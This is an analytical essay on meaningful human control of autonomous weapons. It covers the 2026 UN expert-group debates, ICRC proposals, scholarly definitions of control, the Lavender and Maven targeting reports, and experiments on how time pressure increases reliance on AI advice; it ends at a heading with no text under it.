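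Predictability was nevertheless one of the most disputed subjects in September. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Pakistan called it a condition for judging anticipated effects and added that such a judgement is meaningful only if the weapon behaves consistently. Earlier that morning, Russia had said it still didn't understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability mean or how states would apply them. The United States was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but it opposed a separate prohibition based on them because existing rules already covered the matter. If control means control over effects, Pakistan is right that predictability comes first, and deleting the words "predictable and reliable" on the last night did more damage than reversing "human judgement and control".

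The other ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if the motive is profit, but can lose that protection by stealing them for the enemy. Better sensors would help only partly, because the meaning of a gesture depends on its context. The ICRC notes, for example, that some states take a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A fighter can become protected within seconds by being wounded or surrendering, so even the five-minute search is too long. The ICRC adds that using many such weapons at once could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

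For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status doesn't depend on how someone is using them at the time. Such objects are also easier to recognise. A weapon designed to detect a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to misidentify a merchant ship, but one designed to detect utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed may well strike civilians fleeing in the same model. In the example, this limit reduces the 0.01 itself. A tank can still stop beside a school, so the ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects.

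By the summer of 2026 the GGE's draft contained neither the ban on weapons that target people nor the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations but offered wording for both. The proposed ban would cover any weapon designed or used so that "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers it, a phrase that also describes anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also argued for the ban because police forces may acquire such weapons once they exist, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. In December *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, still called for this ban.

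### Ireland, Singapore and the British case

The September debate was about what has to remain possible after launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation, but accepted that control may be indirect and need not be constant. It wanted to prevent a single determination before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. It argued that such a determination means less as the operation goes on, because the gap between the judgement and the use of force grows. It held that existing practice already met the standard it proposed.

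Austria, Brazil and Mexico saw the proposal as a possible compromise. Germany liked most of the sentence but suggested dropping "throughout the operation of the system", which could imply the constant control that Ireland had just said it did not mean.

Besides its practical objection about air defence, Singapore objected that giving effect to a judgement throughout the operation seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, it also insisted on the word "anticipated", because the law requires assessing a weapon's expected effects, not predicting them perfectly.

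Ireland and Singapore were talking about different lengths of time. An interception lasts seconds, which is too short for anyone to reconsider, but an air-defence battery may stay switched on for weeks. In that time, its commanders can learn that an airport has reopened, and then narrow the sector the battery covers or switch it off. Singapore's example is therefore a good argument against requiring people to intervene in each engagement, but not against requiring them to keep control of the battery. Ireland's phrase "the operation of the system" could mean either period, and the text would have been clearer if it had specified which.

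In the United Kingdom's account, people make the judgements that the law requires about expected effects and military advantage. Armed forces then carry out these judgements through "measures of control" on the system, how it is used and in what environment. The British delegate warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle would miss the governance that supports lawful conduct at other stages. Czechia's examples in the United Nations transcript were legal review, testing, the permitted target profile, and the conditions under which the weapon starts and stops. Czechia added that a state may not pass the legal judgement itself to another autonomous system.

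This is convincing about the machine itself. If engineers have given a drone a poor target profile, an operator with seconds to react can't do much about it. But although early decisions settle how the weapon will react to a civilian lorry, the engineers can't know which road will fill with refugees on the day of the attack. Only someone with current information can estimate how many lorries there will be. Control across the life cycle therefore has to include a judgement close to the time of use. Switzerland added that an assessment is not enough, because people also have to put the technical and operational measures in place.

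Some states that favour indirect control would not go even that far. The United States agreed that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but it denied that existing law requires them to determine specifically that using the weapon will be lawful, or that they always can in practice. It pointed out that automated measures of control have put human judgements into effect for decades. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful. So two governments can both say that they control a weapon's effects but disagree about whether a person must assess each particular attack.

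### When limits can replace supervision

Older treaties provide some evidence. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and more strictly in 1996, with rules that included fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. A year later most states concluded that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. By contrast, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, exempts some munitions because of their built-in limits. According to the ICRC, an exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must detect and engage a single object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself. States thus accepted built-in limits without supervision for weapons that search briefly for objects, but not for mines that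 remain active among civilians and explode when someone steps on them.

There is a strong case for treating the air-defence system the same way during an interception, because an incoming missile doesn't become a civilian object in flight and the interception ends before the situation can change much. But when a munition circles over a city for hours looking for vans, its targets can change status and civilians can enter the area at any time, so a careful decision at launch soon loses its value.

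Even in favourable cases, the ICRC wants users to be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback. It doesn't let users simply choose limits instead of supervision. Attackers have a continuing duty to call off an unlawful attack, and the ICRC infers from this that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. A technical feature such as a self-deactivation timer doesn't discharge the duty by itself either.

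The ICRC closes what seems to be a loophole for commanders without a communications link, who will never learn that an attack has become unlawful. Commanders must do everything feasible to get up-to-date information, including during the attack where they can. They also can't use the weapon's speed or isolation as an excuse if another feasible weapon would have let a person step in and spare civilians. In that case, the law may require them to use the other weapon.

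This reasoning also explains why air defence should not set the rule for other uses of autonomous weapons. Against a missile that arrives in seconds, a slower weapon under closer human control would usually fail, so choosing the autonomous one gives up no realistic chance to intervene. Against lorries, a commander may well have a remotely piloted drone available, and would then need to justify using an unsupervised weapon instead.

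If no such alternative exists, the commander can still check whether the limits are tight enough. At 40 kilometres an hour, a lorry covers about 3.3 kilometres in five minutes and 20 kilometres in thirty. If both search areas are square, the commander would need an up-to-date picture of about 65 square kilometres to be sure that no civilian lorry could drive into the small area before the drone stopped, and of more than 2,100 square kilometres for the large one. A reconnaissance flight just before launch might provide the smaller picture. Hardly any commander could obtain the larger one and keep it current, so the large search would need someone who can watch it and call it off.

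## Which scholarly definitions can be tested?

A definition of meaningful human control is testable if some observation would show that control was missing. Most definitions scholars have proposed since 2015 include conditions an investigator could check, but they rarely specify how much of each is enough.

### Informed decisions by trained people

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use. They reasoned that states would never adopt a definition that outlawed uncontroversial weapons, and that such a definition would also miss what is new about autonomy. So they looked at soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft beyond visual range, and the defensive systems that at least 30 countries use against incoming missiles, rockets or planes. They concluded that meaningful human control has three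 components.

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide and may depend entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the missile and the situation to judge whether to fire, unlike the person who presses a button when a light comes on and has no other information.

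In an exercise, an investigator could test the first component by changing what the screen shows. An operator who fires either way is not making an informed decision. For the second, the investigator could list the facts that would make the attack unlawful and check whether anyone involved in the decision had access to them. For the third, the investigator could check test and training records. This component fails if, for example, a unit takes a weapon into a city when engineers have tested it only in open desert. Records are easy to check, but a record of a training course doesn't show that anyone learned much from it.

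A commander can meet one component without meeting another. A commander who sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for lorries may decide consciously, yet know too little about civilian traffic to judge whether the attack is lawful.

The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to call off an attack after launch. Horowitz and Scharre point out that nobody could ever recall a thrown rock. But a rock lands almost at once, so it is a poor precedent for a weapon that searches for hours. They also leave open which level of command must have control. In a statement to diplomats the next month, the think tank that published their paper took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS, 2015).

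### Levels of supervision

The remark about the rock was a reply to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and has no connection with the Red Cross. ICRAC's chair set out its case more fully in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), which draws on psychology. Sharkey writes that people reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and that quick reasoning ignores evidence that isn't in view. For example, someone who sees a man firing a rifle takes him for a fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey therefore ranks forms of control by how much deliberation they allow.

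| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
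| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

An investigator can determine the level from the weapon's controls by checking who proposes the target and what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead at level 4 but not at level 3. Sharkey thinks that letting an attack proceed by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

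The level alone doesn't show whether the operator deliberates. Sharkey warns that operators who get a ranked list may simply take the top entry, which would put them at level 3 in practice. An exercise that put an unlawful target at the top of the list would reveal whether they do this. An officer at level 3 who has an hour and independent intelligence to check one proposal has more opportunity to deliberate than an officer at level 2 who must choose among ten targets in twenty seconds. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of an experiment by M. L. Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at this level were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The experiment is good evidence of a danger, but it tested only one interface, so it can't show that every approval role fails.

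Sharkey also lists five necessary conditions for control, starting with "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". No commander has full awareness, so this condition can't distinguish a careful attack from a reckless one. Another condition, "active cognitive participation", is too easy to meet, because almost any operator could claim it.

### Different rules for different weapons

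Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), think it is a mistake to look for one level of control that suits every weapon. They begin with three roles for the human. The person should act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from causing an attack on protected people or excessive harm. Human involvement should also ensure that someone can be held legally responsible if the weapon breaks the law. And a moral agent, rather than a machine, should make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

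They would turn these functions into "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets a level of human control, using a scale adapted from Sharkey's. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on any exception. Level 3 could be enough where planners have already chosen the targets and the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed. It would be the minimum for an armed robot sentry on the Korean border, so that someone can check whether a person it targets is wounded or surrendering. Level 4 might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. Loitering, learning and operating in a swarm are each reasons to require more human control.

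Rules of this sort are easier to test than any general definition, because both halves describe facts. If states agreed on level 2 for loitering munitions over towns, a log of a strike on a target nobody had chosen would prove a violation. Amoroso and Tamburrini also suggest that states might have to tell each other which weapons they exempt from the default and why. Outsiders could then compare the logs with those declarations.

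Amoroso and Tamburrini describe level 4 as supervision by a person who can override the program and abort the attack, but they leave out the short time limit that made Sharkey reject it. So one army could allow three seconds for a veto and another three minutes, and both could report level 4. The exception for defensive systems is also too wide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are defensive, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. An exception based on what a system can hit would be safer, since a battery that can engage only rockets can't destroy an aircraft by mistake.

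The three functions are harder to observe than the rules. An exercise can simulate a malfunction and show whether the operator stops it. But if two operators click "approve" after the same number of seconds, a log can't show which of them weighed the value of a life.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account doesn't require a person at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees every reason to step outside and help a stranger but can't do it lacks this control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act,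 and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a system reports whether children are near a target. It tracks their presence if two statements are true:

- if children were there, the system would report them;
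- if no children were there, it would not.

Both statements are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record doesn't establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by relying on snow in the background. It would score 100 out of 100 on 50 wolves on snow and 50 huskies on grass, but zero if the backgrounds were swapped. A test of tracking should therefore change one thing at a time. The system fails if its behaviour stays the same when a relevant fact changes, or changes when only an irrelevant one does, such as the snow. The same method works for reasons. When commanders decide to spare a type of vehicle, the weapon should stop attacking it.

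Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An investigator could ask everyone involved what the system can't do and who would answer for a mistake. Tracing fails if no single person could have answered both questions.

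An invented case shows how a system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. A drone attacks radar stations but holds its fire whenever people are nearby, as its commanders want. It has done so in every trial and mission, all of them in daylight. Its engineers know that its cameras miss people in the dark, but they consider how the drone is used to be the army's business, and their report never reached the units. The commanders accept responsibility but believe the drone works equally well at night. By day the drone tracks the relevant reasons, but nobody both knows about the flaw and feels responsible enough to stop the first night mission. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is more than a way to find someone to blame afterwards.

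Conversely, a mine can satisfy tracing but fail tracking. An officer lays anti-vehicle mines across a road to stop tanks. She knows that any heavy vehicle will set them off and that she will have to answer for the results, so tracing holds. Then the two sides agree on a ceasefire. She no longer has a reason to destroy vehicles, but the mines will still explode under a tractor, so tracking fails. If her unit can clear the road in time, however, the unit and its mines together do respond to her reasons. The test result therefore depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system.

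Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on whose reasons count, and the definition requires only that they be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what its user wants and the user understands it. They reply that control doesn't guarantee good conduct, which is fair, since war crimes are often well controlled. But two investigators could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it meets the definition, because they count different people's reasons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise observes that tracking is not value neutral.

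One remedy is to count only reasons that actually favor or weigh against an action, regardless of what the person in charge wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Veluwenkamp recognizes that if some reasons apply equally to everyone, a system could respond to them perfectly without being under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come with a role, such as a supervisor's duty to students, so a system that responds to them responds to the person who holds the role. They accept that this limits the account to cases where there is such a person.

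Their main example shows why checking single actions is not enough. An AI agent manages the correspondence of a research group's leader and declines some meetings on her behalf. Each refusal has a sound reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a marginal subject. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students, because they tend to write at short notice, even though she considers supervising them one of her most important commitments. A reviewer would miss this failure by checking the refusals one by one, but would see it by comparing the refusal rates for students and journalists.

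### Four properties for engineers

Several Delft researchers, including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, have tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can build. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties and apply them to automated cars and to software that scores job interviews.

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a statement of the situations in which it can and ought to operate, and it stays within them.
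- People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge.
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the system does to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property amounts to ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. In the hiring example, a manager has the final say but gets no explanation of the scores. If the manager merely signs off on the software's list, the manager's authority exceeds their ability, and it would be wrong to hold them responsible.

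The other properties can be checked just as simply. For the first, an investigator can ask for the written limits and look for cases outside them. The second fails when the driver believes the car is in control but the car's software assigns control to the driver. For the fourth, the investigator can pick one rejected candidate and look for the people who set the pass mark and chose the training data. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than tracing did, since a responsible person could exist without leaving any record. But a record of who made a decision doesn't show whether they understood its moral significance.

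They consider each property necessary but don't claim that the four together are sufficient. Each property also comes in degrees. They argue that a system entirely lacking one is not under meaningful human control, but that deciding how much is enough requires a detailed study of the context. Testing for these properties therefore gives a clear result only when one is entirely absent.

### Control spread over many people

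Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also report Merel Ekelhof's criticism that the concept ignores the operational context. Ekelhof argues that armed forces distribute control across the whole targeting process, so a definition that concentrates on the last operator is misleading. Horowitz and Scharre's description of air strikes supports this. On a pre-planned strike, lawyers, staff and commanders have already approved the target, and the pilot may have had no part in choosing it.

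Roorda (2015) goes further in *NATO's targeting process* and argues that NATO's procedure for selecting and attacking targets can keep autonomous weapons under control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. On this view, commanders who follow the procedure will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and any who use it elsewhere are clearly responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone close to the attack, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Citing the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to assess before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately. Commanders can be required to make these assessments even when they are unable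 to. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related objection to the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is sufficient. Such control may work for targets that planners know in advance, but not well for targets that turn up during the mission.

Ekelhof's point changes what an investigator should examine, but control can still be tested. For each judgement the law requires, the investigator can find out who made it, with what information and how long before the strike. Suppose a lawyer approves a warehouse as a target on Monday, a planner sets the flight path on Tuesday, families take shelter in the building on Wednesday, and a pilot launches on Thursday. All three officers did their jobs, but an inquiry into the pilot alone would miss that nobody was assigned to check the building again before the strike.

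### A floor in existing law

Legal scholars worry instead that a demand for control could weaken the rules that already protect civilians. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, accepts the phrase's vagueness, which can help states agree first and settle the details later. But she wants distinction, proportionality and precaution to serve as a floor, so that nobody can interpret "meaningful human control" in a way that undermines them.

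Crootof gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. In many cases the guided munition would put fewer soldiers at risk and, because it is more accurate, harm fewer civilians. ICRAC's definition might still favor the bomber, because its crew can see the area and turn back. Crootof would reject outright any definition that prioritizes human control even when doing so puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk.

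This test is useful because it compares the harm expected with and without the extra control. Horowitz and Scharre's definition should pass, since it ties the information an operator needs to whether the attack is lawful. The test is less clear when a control lowers the risk to civilians but raises it for soldiers, as requiring an aircrew to fly closer and look again might. Existing law does not guarantee that precautions will never burden attackers, so a definition that added some risk for soldiers to protect civilians would not necessarily fall below Crootof's floor.

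### Can the standard be put into practice?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, the phrase could become an empty platitude. Crootof adds that, under their definition, states will instead argue about what counts as "informed", "sufficient" and "proper training". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite Cummings's similar complaint that the concept is ill-defined.

Some scholars have proposed working frameworks. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* merges earlier proposals into a sequence. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on where and when it operates. That awareness and those limits make the weapon's effects predictable, and all of these support accountability. After a bad strike, an investigator could follow the sequence backwards to find the step that failed. In *Taming Killer Robots*,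 Cook recommends a test with three factors, which are time, geography and discernment. Unlike time and geography, discernment has no obvious unit of measurement.

The critics are right that nobody has supplied general thresholds. Investigators can still use the standard, because they can often show that control was absent without knowing exactly how much would have been enough. The table lists what an investigator could look for under each definition.

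| Definition | Observation that would show a violation | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre: informed decisions, sufficient information, testing and training | The operator fires whatever the screen shows, or nobody in the chain had access to a fact that made the attack unlawful | How much information is sufficient, and which level of command must have it |
| Sharkey: deliberation about each target | The attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, or operators accept an unlawful target placed at the top of a list | How much time and awareness deliberation needs |
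| Amoroso and Tamburrini: a level of control set by mission, place and type of weapon | The log shows a lower level than the agreed rule requires | Which exceptions states would accept, and how short a veto period may be |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | The system behaves the same after a morally relevant fact or reason changes | Whose reasons count, and how reliable the response must be |
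| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | No single person could have known both the system's limits and their own responsibility for it | What being "in the position to understand" covers |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: four design properties | No written limits exist, user and machine each assign control to the other, authority exceeds ability, or no recorded human decision lies behind an outcome | How much of each property is enough |

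## How much time does a real decision need?

A person needs enough time to answer the question on which an attack depends, and the answer must still be true when the weapon hits. The first requirement concerns deliberation time and the second concerns the age of the decision, and the two can vary independently. An officer may study a target for two hours and attack it three days later, or decide in ten seconds while watching a live picture.

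Much of the recent evidence comes from Lavender and Maven, two systems that help armed forces find targets. People approve the strikes, so neither system is an autonomous weapon. But if the approval is only a formality, such a system differs little from a weapon that picks its own targets.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described the Lavender system, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People whose rating passed a threshold became potential targets, about 37,000 of them at the peak.

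About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the only check for suspected junior militants was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

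Twenty seconds is enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, but that check could catch a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, and B.'s check would have passed every man among them. The real number may have been higher, because the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. An hour per target would not have helped B. unless he had also been given a different question and the evidence to answer it.

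The number of targets doesn't explain the 20 seconds either. Fifty targets at that speed take 17 minutes. In an eight-hour day with no other duties, B. could have given each of them more than nine minutes. A hundred officers on that schedule could have reviewed all 37,000 in under twelve days, spending 15 minutes on each.

Another officer defended the short check, saying that a junior militant is not worth the manpower and that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". He has a point if a proper investigation takes hours, since at four hours per target the same hundred officers would have needed about six months. But he would match the effort to the target's rank, and the harm from a mistake doesn't depend on rank. A man wrongly marked as a junior militant is a civilian, probably at home with his family. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths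 for each junior militant.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In an article last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that Lavender selects targets autonomously or that the army uses it in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence. Under IDF rules, a trained analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. In a response to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

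If staff followed these rules, more human work went into each strike than B.'s 20 seconds. B. said that permission to bomb was subject to an examination of collateral damage, but that examination covers who else might die, so it would not reveal that the man was not a militant. The rest of the dispute is about facts. The military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. The article gives no time for any of the steps, and the 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work.

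Time-stamped records could settle much of this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. It still finds that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

The accusations have continued. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found that Lavender violated IHL. *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026) discusses new testimony about AI targeting from within the Israeli military. In November, Ben Daniel (2026) argued in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions".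 If B.'s description is accurate, that appearance could arise because a 20-second approval and a careful one can leave the same entry in a file.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes the figure from the Washington Post. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total for the joint American and Israeli attack, aided by the Maven Smart System, at more than 1,000. Maven is a software platform, powered by Palantir, that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets.

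A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. One person reviewing them all in turn would have about 86 seconds for each, but several people sharing the work could spend longer. The number of people who must be on duty equals the targets per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes.

| Review time per target | Staff hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty around the clock |
|---|---|---|
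| 20 seconds | under 6 | fewer than 1 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | about 10 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | about 83 |

In eight-hour shifts, the 15-minute review takes about 31 people and the two-hour review about 250. The American military could staff either. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), although most presumably do other work. Time would be short only if a single commander had to approve every strike personally, which would leave 86 seconds for each.

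The reviews could also have taken place before that day. O'Connor writes that in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. So there was a list, but we can't tell from this when anyone had vetted it. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day for the 30 days before the war could have spent 2.4 hours on each of 1,000 targets without changing the first day's strike rate.

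Official statements about speed don't settle how much time a real decision needs. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports Cooper saying that AI helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Brennan also cites a general who said that threat intelligence now reaches cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Faster delivery of that kind gives a crew fresher information without taking anything away from deliberation. But people lose some control if the hours saved were hours they had spent weighing the evidence.

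Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, believes some of them were. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review intelligence and make sure targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. But he gave no figure, and we can't work one out from the strike rate.

### When an approval goes stale

Vetting a target early allows more deliberation, but the information may be out of date by the time of the strike. The officers in Abraham's account said that Israeli aircraft sometimes bombed a house at night when the target wasn't there, because nobody had verified his location in real time. In earlier wars, an officer had to know when the target was at home before authorising an attack. Even a flawless investigation of the man's role would not have protected the people in the house. Press reports attribute the strike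 on a school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, partly to outdated intelligence.

How quickly an approval becomes outdated depends on what it covers. Suppose the relevant facts change at random, and the first change comes after an average time T. The chance that at least one fact has changed by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). A commander who will accept a 5% chance of acting on outdated facts has to strike within about 0.051 × T of last checking them. The values of T below are invented.

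| Target | Average time until a relevant fact changes | Age at which the risk reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in traffic | 10 minutes | 31 seconds |
| House where a fighter sleeps | 10 hours | 31 minutes |
| Radar bunker | 100 days | 5 days |

Even 5% is a lot in a large campaign. If an air force struck 1,000 targets at exactly this limit, it should expect about 50 of the approvals to be out of date. An approval can also go out of date when the target itself hasn't changed, for example if families take shelter beside the bunker.

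A 15-minute review of the vehicle would be out of date before it finished. People therefore have to split the decision. They can settle the slow questions in advance, such as whether that unit's vehicles are lawful targets and what would rule out an attack, and leave only a quick check of the current scene for the end. Ten seconds can be enough for that check, provided somebody has settled the earlier questions and the operator knows what to look for.

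With an autonomous weapon, no person takes a final look at the target before the strike, so the information behind the approval gets older for as long as the weapon searches. This is the reason to limit duration, as the GGE's December 2025 draft suggested. But such a limit covers only the time the weapon spends flying and searching, not the age of the information at approval or the wait before launch. If a commander approves an attack using six-hour-old information, waits an hour, and launches a drone limited to 30 minutes, the drone may strike on information seven and a half hours old without exceeding its limit. A treaty that limits duration therefore also needs a rule about how old the information can be at launch.

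### What hurry does to checking

There is experimental evidence that people under time pressure rely more on a machine's advice. It is less clear whether they also accept more of its mistakes.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had members of the public prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, a correct but second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. In the second of two experiments, which had 316 participants, some saw a 60-second countdown on each puzzle but were free to overrun it.

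| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice first: wrong or second-best advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| AI advice first: time per puzzle | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Own answer first: wrong or second-best advice followed | 36% | 44% |
| Own answer first: time per puzzle | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant. Yet the average score of the people who saw the advice first fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, because the advice was usually good. A supervisor who looked only at overall accuracy would barely have noticed that people were checking less.

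The order of the steps seems to have mattered about as much as the time. People who answered before seeing the advice, under the timer, followed bad advice about as often as unhurried people who saw the advice first (44% and 41%), and they took 21 seconds less per puzzle. A 60-second minimum would have passed the slower group and failed the faster one. This is a problem for target-finding systems, where the machine's answer always comes first because the reviewer learns of a target only when the system proposes it.

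In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. The timer did not significantly increase their reliance on bad advice, apparently because people who had worked with it kept hurrying after it was removed. If soldiers behave the same way, a unit used to a fast campaign may keep hurrying long after it has more time.

Newer findings are more mixed. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and gave a final one of their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and they changed their own answers more often after two seconds of viewing than after ten.

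When the system was wrong, its verdict made people less accurate at every speed. Compared with their first answers, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% when they had two seconds to look and by 31% when they had ten. The difference between the speeds was not significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even with ten seconds, which is longer than most people take on this task when unhurried, many participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

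Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants depended less on the AI.

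No one in these studies was deciding whom to kill. Reviewers of military targets may check more carefully because they know lives depend on the answer, but they may also never find out which of their approvals were mistakes. The results suggest that time pressure makes people rely more on the machine, and that removing it does not ensure they catch the machine's errors.

### Can a minimum time work as a rule?

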